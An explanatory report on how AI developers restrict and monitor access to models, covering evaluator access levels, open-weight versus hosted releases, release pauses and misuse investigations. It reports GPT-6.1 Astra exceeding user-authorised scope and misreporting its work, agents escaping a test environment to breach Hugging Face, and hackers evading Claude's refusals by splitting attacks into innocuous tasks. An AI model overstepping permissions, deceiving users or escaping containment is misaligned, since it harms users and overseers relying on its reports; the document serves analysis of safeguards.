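A company has both commercial and safety reasons to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of the company's own. The rival takes away business, and its copy may lack the original's guardrails. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to an older model. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic told users when this happened, except when it suspected distillation. AI researchers accused the company of misleading users and hampering open-source work,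 and within two days it apologised and began telling users about those switches too.

Secrecy may have made the guardrail harder to evade, which would have served both safety and business. But a researcher comparing models could have unknowingly published results about the wrong one. Anthropic's quick reversal suggests it did not think the secrecy was essential, though it doesn't show why the company chose it.

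A company's conduct is probably better evidence of why it restricts access to a model than its stated reasons. A company that cares mainly about safety should be willing to turn away paying customers, relax a restriction once an equally capable model is free to download, and show its evidence to people it doesn't control. A company protecting its market would be reluctant to do any of these. These signs are not conclusive, since a profitable company can afford to do some of these things for show. Letting outsiders examine the evidence matters most, because otherwise nobody else can check the company's claims about danger.

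### What researchers cannot study

Outside researchers who study a hosted model see only what the provider chooses to show. This is a serious objection to the safety argument for structured access, since closed models are often the most capable and outsiders may find dangers the developer missed.

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers and examined 66 papers on AI safety to find out what researchers lacked. Of the 37 papers by industry researchers, 26 used models that the researchers or their organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models, five used an API and two combined several kinds of access. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their users intend, used an API.

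The papers can't show which projects researchers gave up. Seven interviewees, all mainly in universities, said access affected what they chose to study. One had dropped entire projects. Another wanted to study how models change after fine-tuning but could do so only if a provider allowed it, because fine-tuning the largest open models was too expensive and complicated. The sample is small, and the papers came from five AI labs and work that cited them, so the exact proportions may not apply to the whole field. Still, the interviews make it hard to claim that a standard API was enough.

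Eight interviewees also complained that providers told them too little about the models. If a model behaves strangely, a researcher needs to know whether it learned the behaviour from its data or developed it in some other way. One published analysis made valid observations of a model's odd behaviour but wrongly attributed it to training on human feedback. The writer later learned from several sources that the model had never had that training.

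The access researchers needed depended on the kind of research they did. Those testing what a model can do often needed only to send it a large number of requests, though university groups could not always afford this. Those studying how a model works internally needed far more access, and one interviewee said, "At least at our current level of understanding, you'd need everything." In 2023, most researchers studying model internals were still working on small models, so a lack of access to the largest ones was not yet holding them back.

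Bucknall and Trager recommend that providers build a research API with more functions than the commercial one. It would offer:

- details of each model's size, data and fine-tuning, in confidence where necessary
- the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and control over how it picks among them
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of the method
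- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Bucknall and Trager left the model's internal workings off the list because they considered them too sensitive. That was a cautious choice, and researchers who need the deepest access gain little from it. A research API also creates new openings for attackers, costs money that the provider may never recover, and raises legal questions about disclosing training data. If researchers receive information in confidence, they may be unable to publish findings that depend on it. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving deeper access only to people who have earned more trust, and letting a board independent of the company's own research decide who qualifies.

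### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies graded access to outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators with black-box access send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. White-box access lets evaluators examine and change the model's internal states and retrain it towards goals they choose.

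Even black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. An evaluator may receive a version of the model without trained refusals, or have the safety classifiers switched off. Otherwise a refusal might hide the model's ability to answer, and the evaluator would miss a capability that someone could later reach with a jailbreak.

Grey-box access can reveal behaviour that is too rare to find reliably by sampling the model's answers. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous question with "Yes" once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who can read the probabilities of possible first tokens can find it with a single request. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. With white-box access, evaluators can trace and alter the model's internal calculations, which has exposed harmful behaviour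 that ordinary questioning missed.

Each increase in access also exposes more of what the developer wants to protect. Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and in some circumstances an attacker with white-box access could recover some of the weights. This could undermine the claim that users cannot remove the limits. Charnock and colleagues respond that evaluators can work through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or visit the developer's offices. Accounts can expire automatically, and contracts can forbid disclosure. A trusted evaluator could still leak a method for defeating a classifier, but the company would know who had access and could close the account.

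They combine model access with information and time into three levels. Each includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions without refusals or classifiers | Outline of training data, system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
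| AL2 | Fine-tune on their own data, see token probabilities and classifier responses | Detailed evaluation methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Examine and alter internal states, choose training goals, test classifiers directly | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

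The levels are meant to clarify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign. The Code says that outside evaluators should have such access and allows three standards for it: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

The Code requires companies, after a model's release, to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. That seems reasonable, but the Code does not state this, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

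The Code defines best practice by what providers generally accept, so an industry that offers little access has some influence over the minimum expected of it. The Code is firmer about time, treating 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have given much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time they can run existing tests, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that fail.

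Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2, and say several have offered parts of it. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The case for deeper access to closed models relies on evidence from open-weight models that these methods find more, since outside researchers lacked the access to do the same research on closed ones.

Access for evaluators also differs from access for researchers in general. A company can satisfy the Code by admitting a few organisations for a month, which would do nothing for the university researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed. Even the chosen evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers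 can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Brundage and colleagues would replace these arrangements with audits like those of company accounts. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, choose their own criteria, and examine the company's decisions and internal use of the model as well as the model itself. They describe four levels of assurance and think the industry currently reaches the lowest at best. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they do not think anyone can yet carry out such an audit.

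## Open weights, hosting or no release: developers' choices in 2025 and 2026

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later, under the same safety rules, it released GPT-5, its stronger new flagship model, only through ChatGPT and the API.

OpenAI explained its release of gpt-oss mostly by saying that open models would help small organisations, people in emerging markets, and anyone who needed to adapt a model or keep data on their own machines. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI also wanted developers around the world to build on American models. Competition was probably part of the reason. In January 2025, less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit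 that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

To make the safety case for gpt-oss, OpenAI had to show that the model would stay below the High level of dangerous capability even with its safeguards removed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

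In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported retraining gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for High capability in both fields and did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was also below the threshold. It was only slightly better at biology than other open models.

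OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It relied on monitoring and account bans to reduce the risk, so it could hardly have published the model's weights under its own rules. It also had no commercial reason to publish them, so the rules may not have affected its decision.

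OpenAI's test on gpt-oss was much better than no test. When DeepSeek published the weights of v3.2 in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety testing before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, though DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. OpenAI's test, however, only showed what its own staff could get out of the model in 2025. People will have the weights for years, and may find better ways to retrain the model or connect it to better tools.

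### Meta closes its flagship

Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open weights. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave mainly commercial reasons for publishing them. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them hurt its revenue less than it would hurt OpenAI's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers to improve the tools Meta used.

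A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

The split is consistent with both essays. Meta can still attract outside developers with an open model while keeping its best model where it can monitor and change it. But Zuckerberg wrote both essays before either Muse model existed, and a purely commercial explanation fits equally well. A company that has spent heavily to catch up with its rivals may not want to give them the resulting model. The 2024 argument for openness was strongest when Meta was behind, because a free model takes business from companies selling better ones.

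### Marginal risk

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models as well as with its own threshold. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had argued for this kind of comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper. They asked people to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

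Suppose fraudsters using existing tools succeed 100 times a year, and a new open model would raise this to 103. The model's marginal risk is three frauds a year, even if the fraudsters use it for all 103.

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The assessor identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The assessor then gathers evidence of the risk an open model adds, judges how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The third step matters most for phishing. A model can write a convincing email, but email services and browsers still block many malicious links and attachments, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

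They applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some, often the comparison with existing tools. In most areas, the research could not show how much risk open models added. One exception was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, a problem they thought open image models had made considerably worse.

A year earlier, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should hold back the weights of the most capable models, at least at first. They agreed that open-source software had done a great deal of good and that most models should be open, but they worried that a small number of future models might give substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers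 special access, paying for outside audits and letting the public influence how companies run their models.

The two papers disagree less than people often suppose, since Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss the models of their time and Seger and colleagues those to come. They differ over what to do when evidence is missing. If nobody has shown that a model adds risk, marginal risk analysis gives little reason to restrict it. Seger and colleagues would put more of the burden of proof on the developer, because a release, unlike a restriction, can't be undone.

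Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but the baseline it is measured against shifts, as it did between the releases of GPT-2's different sizes. Ten releases that each add three frauds a year look minor individually but together add 30. Competition makes the problem worse, because each developer can cite the others' releases to justify its own. Transformer describes the reasoning as being that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, a developer may as well release another.

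A limit such as OpenAI's High threshold prevents this as long as it stays fixed. OpenAI's framework tracks a capability only if, among other criteria, the risk is "net new". If OpenAI judged newness against the models people could already download, its limit would rise as other developers' models improved.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside OpenAI

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones but fell short on staying within the scope its user had authorised and on how it reported its work to the user (*‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’*, CNN report in Egypt Independent, 2026).

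Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Developers want an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to keep going when it meets an obstacle such as a missing file. But an agent trained to persist may also treat a permission the user never gave as a problem to solve. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was also more prone to deception than its predecessors. The two faults are worse together because a user who relies on the agent's own report might never learn that it had overstepped.

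Most of the guardrails described so far are meant to stop malicious users. They would do little about this fault, because an honest customer could trigger it with an ordinary request, and checks on the customer's identity or wording would find nothing wrong. Hosting would let OpenAI switch the model off after a bad incident, but not restore data the model had deleted or undo a break-in. OpenAI had reason to worry about break-ins, because in July its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face.

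OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, described the decision as holding a model back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's models now go through three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company says these measures slow its releases.

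Under this system, a model can be good enough for employees but not for customers. "No release" is therefore only a partial restriction, because employees can still give the model access to the company's code and internal systems. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, noted in its summary of the same post that OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring once employees are using the model.

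Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for the decision but should not have been the one to make it. A different company, or OpenAI in a worse financial position, might have released the same model. Jain's statement gave no test scores, so outsiders could not tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether earlier models would have passed.

### What Anthropic paused

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many headlines reported that Anthropic was delaying its next model by six weeks. The essay describes four separate measures, and only one of them lasts six weeks:

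| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next-generation model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights, and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve, with no date | The classifiers were below the standard that more capable models need |
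| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To slow the process of AI improving AI |

Of Anthropic's two delays, to model releases and to training, the release pause is the one that concerns access. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches. Johnson's opening merges the pause with the training delay and describes a six-week wait for a model's release. Scripps News, which carried a CNN report, kept the two separate, as did Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, which added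 that smaller-scale research would continue.

Delaying a model's pretraining postpones the decision about access, because there is no model to release yet. The release pause, by contrast, applied to models Anthropic had already built, and the reason was a fault in the guardrails around them.

The training delay was also partly about access, since one of its purposes was to protect the weights from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also replacing outside software with its own and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

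Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and thought it slightly underestimated the effect. He estimated that the 14-day rule would matter more if Anthropic kept to it permanently, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

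The two assessments measure different things. Six weeks can be a long time for a company trying to sell the best model, even if it barely affects how soon dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figures also depend on a model of how AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has been able to test at the capability levels in question.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It also reports that the company's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The earlier disclosure makes the November announcement less newsworthy. The post concedes that it also makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

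According to the same post, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The release pause either began after that or covered only more capable models, and Amodei's wording fits both. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, what it calls employee-like access. These evaluators could presumably confirm what the company held back and when, if it let them publish that.

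### What weighed on the decisions

Revenue explains the choice between hosting and publishing better than it explains the delays. Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). If a company like that published its best model, other firms could sell access to it without paying for the training. A company that earns its money from advertising, as Meta does, would lose less by publishing. OpenAI could afford to publish gpt-oss because it began selling a better model two days later.

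Revenue was a reason against the delays. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). OpenAI likewise said that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Neither company quantified these losses.

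Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, opened about 7% higher after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because, as Tech Trenches notes, MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes at the end of that day, which forces funds that track the indexes to buy the shares.

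OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but only hosted GPT-5 because of misuse risk, which also delayed Anthropic's releases. Both developers assessed each model together with its guardrails. The same model could be acceptable to host with a good classifier but not with a poor one, and unacceptable to release as open weights. Better classifiers can therefore lead to wider access, and their quality now affects when developers launch models.

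Being able to withdraw a model is a reason to host it, but the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows the limits of withdrawal. A developer can use a hosted launch as a test when the likely faults are rude or inaccurate answers, as OpenAI in effect did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. If the model is an agent that can act on other people's systems, the developer has to be confident in its behaviour before anyone outside uses it.

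Competition pushed developers to release models, but it also gave them a reason to support limits on release. DeepSeek's success made it harder for OpenAI to publish nothing, and in a close race any delay helps rivals. But a company that has just held back a model has a reason to want the same rule for everyone. Amodei asked for laws that would let regulators block a release. OpenAI called for common standards so that developers who put safety first would not be at a disadvantage. If these proposals worked, they would help the public, and they would also reduce the competitive disadvantage created by decisions the two companies had already made.

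### How long a limit can last

A limit on a hosted model matters only until an equally capable model is free to download. Estimates of how long that takes vary. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. In June 2026 the Stimson Center cited Lambert's estimate of six to nine months.

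ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a more recent Epoch finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The figure is relevant to open models because many of the strongest are Chinese, but some Chinese models are available only through hosting, and some open models, such as gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, are American.

If open models lag hosted ones by seven months, a hosted model released on 1 January would be matched by an open model around 1 August, or between May and September using the Institute's range. With a seven-month lag, even perfect guardrails on the hosted model would keep the capability from misusers for only seven months. If software companies need ten months to repair the flaws that such a model can find, that lag would give attackers three months to use an open model against unrepaired systems.

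If the developer had the model ready on 1 January but waited six weeks to release it, the effect would depend on how open developers make progress. If they work independently, their model still arrives around 1 August, and the guardrails on the hosted model matter for only five and a half months. If they depend entirely on studying the released model, their model arrives in mid-September instead, and the gap remains seven months.

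ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind American ones if they could not learn from American models and methods, for example through distillation. On that view, delaying a model's release also slows some of the developers trying to copy it, and ChinaTalk concludes that delays would probably preserve the American lead. The estimate is rough because it combines the effect of computing power with scarce evidence about how much distillation helps.

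Epoch counts from public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this reason. The release date is the right starting point for estimating how long a public guardrail matters, but the date internal use began is better for estimating how much time a developer has to warn software companies before an open model appears.

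The average lag across many skills can also differ greatly from the lag in one of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that open models trail by eleven months in biology, nine in mathematics, six in writing and two in programming. The average is seven months, but a guardrail against hacking would lose most of its value after two, because writing an attack on a computer system draws on many of the same skills as programming. In ChinaTalk's assessment, Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. Code is easy to learn from because a developer can run it to see whether it works.

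An open model can also be dangerous if it is good enough for a harmful task, even when the best hosted model is better. If a certain kind of cyberattack needs the ability that hosted models had a year ago, and open models lag by seven months, a suitable open model is probably already available. Lag estimates are also generally based on models as their developers published them, whereas an attacker can retrain one for a single purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

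Open models could also trail by much longer in biology than they do on average. If a hosted model refuses to answer questions about making pathogens, other developers can't use its outputs to train their own models on that subject, and developers of open models may have removed such material from their training data.

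## What monitoring of hosted models has caught

A provider that fails to block a harmful request can still find it later in its records. Anthropic and OpenAI employ investigators to look for misuse and publish threat reports on selected cases. These reports are the main public evidence of how well monitoring works.

### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring starts with logs, in which a provider can record each request's text, answer, account, time, payment method and IP address. Staff could never read more than a small fraction of these logs, as ChatGPT has 1 billion users according to Myers (2026) in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*. Software therefore sorts them first. Safety classifiers flag forbidden content, and other programs look for odd behaviour, such as an account that sends several requests a second.

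Staff then examine what the software has flagged. For the US midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI set up a centre in San Francisco where more than a dozen people worked around the clock, reviewing prompts the software had flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election.

Investigators can often use one suspicious account to find others, by looking for accounts that share an IP address or a payment card, send near-identical prompts, or become active at the same times. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a network of Russian accounts. The accounts promoted a supposed expert community in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

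Once investigators are confident, the provider bans the accounts. It may also try to stop the same people from signing up again, as OpenAI did with a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. It can warn victims, inform the authorities and pass technical details to other AI companies. It can use what it learns to improve its automatic flags. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, and it used its analysis of them to update its classifiers.

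Companies publish a threat report last, if at all. A useful report includes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web domains, server addresses and files that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

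The hackers picked the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. They also pretended to be security professionals testing defences. Each job looked legitimate by itself, so Claude's trained refusals did not block the work. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

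People approved the main steps. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated from the speed and number of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as a discovery, so the hackers had to check them.

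Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it persisted. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It publicly disclosed the attack in November, about two months after detecting it.

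Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long the hackers used Claude before anyone noticed, but they had time to steal data from some victims. Anthropic also found evidence that they had given other teams access to victims' networks for continued spying. The bans stopped the group from using Claude but could not remove anyone from a network they had already entered. Only the victims could do that, so warning them probably mattered more than the bans.

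Several security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement. Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were all off the shelf and criticised the lack of indicators, CyberScoop reported. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had played down the human role.

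These doubts are mostly about how much of the work Claude did, and they weaken the 80 to 90% figure more than the claim that Anthropic caught real hackers. Speed and volume show how busy Claude was, but a person who spends ten minutes choosing the right weakness may contribute more than an agent that spends four hours scanning for it. Anthropic also describes the hackers' tools as overwhelmingly open source, which fits Beaumont's point about familiar techniques.

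The missing indicators were a more practical failing. Without them, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. Anthropic has since published indicators for some cases. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, lists the domains and a server address behind a network of deceptive dating apps.

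### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

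The requests also looked ordinary. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anthropic recognised a campaign when hundreds of accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, always drawing on the same narrow skill.

Anthropic connected the accounts through their IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that saw the same behaviour. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers. Moonshot spread its work over hundreds of accounts of different types, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic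 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies relied on resellers that ran large pools of fake accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

After the February disclosure, the campaigns grew. By September Anthropic had found further ones from seven Chinese companies, including all three it had already named:

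| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
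| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure; it bought saved exchanges from data vendors |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. They cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detection, so the table can't show how fast distillation grew. But the companies continued despite bans and public accusations. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, averaging about one request per account every 100 seconds. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

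By February, Anthropic had built classifiers to detect distillation and tightened its checks on educational, start-up and security research accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. By September, it was trying to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it could act against them together. It could also require suspicious users to prove their identity. To make Claude's answers less useful for training other models, it showed a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

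OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week over distillation, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a report on a note OpenAI published on 20 November. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered the hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, but only 0.2% with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 0.2% rate held outside the test, 2,000 of every million attempts would still succeed.

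Hiding the reasoning may also achieve less than these figures suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of a smaller model on a larger model's work in programming and defensive security, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries ordinary users get. The copy given the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and it fell behind when it had less. OpenAI still thinks hiding the reasoning can limit how good at cyberattacks a model trained this way becomes.

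AI companies routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where illicit distillation ends and standard practice begins. The campaigns' use of fake identities and stolen payment cards is easier to condemn than the copying itself. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it supports US limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. That gives Anthropic's account some support, though OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek.

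A copy without the original's guardrails may be dangerous in subjects the rival did not set out to copy. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little on either subject. Anthropic gave no figures, but if it is right, a hosted model's refusal to discuss pathogens would do less to keep open models behind in biology, because a rival could copy the general reasoning and find the facts elsewhere.

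### OpenAI's report of October 2026

OpenAI had expected people to run influence operations on GPT-3, and such operations now make up much of the misuse it reports. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. The local people they hired to interview experts and write reports apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish outlet covered one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by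 suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

OpenAI rated the operation's impact at five, the second-highest level on the scale and the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted. The people behind the Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' articles and pitch them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

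In the Russian case, the text that ChatGPT wrote accounted for a small part of the harm. The operators used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and only a minority of their work involved making fake material with AI. Without ChatGPT, they would have lost little more than a convenient way to write those reports. But the reports described the whole operation, including parts that did not use AI. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the shortcut had helped get the operators caught.

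The operators' paperwork was also unreliable, because they exaggerated and even asked the model to find events they could take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm all of the operators' claims, and it did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

### How much abuse hosting prevents

These cases suggest that monitoring more often interrupts misuse after some of the harm is done than prevents it. Anthropic disrupted a Russian espionage group that had already taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. The dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks of April 2026. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and the deception was not visible within any single conversation.

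In another case, criminals went from one stolen developer access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation like the one into GTG-1002 is too slow to stop such an attack, but it may prevent the next one, since the same criminals often plan to attack more victims.

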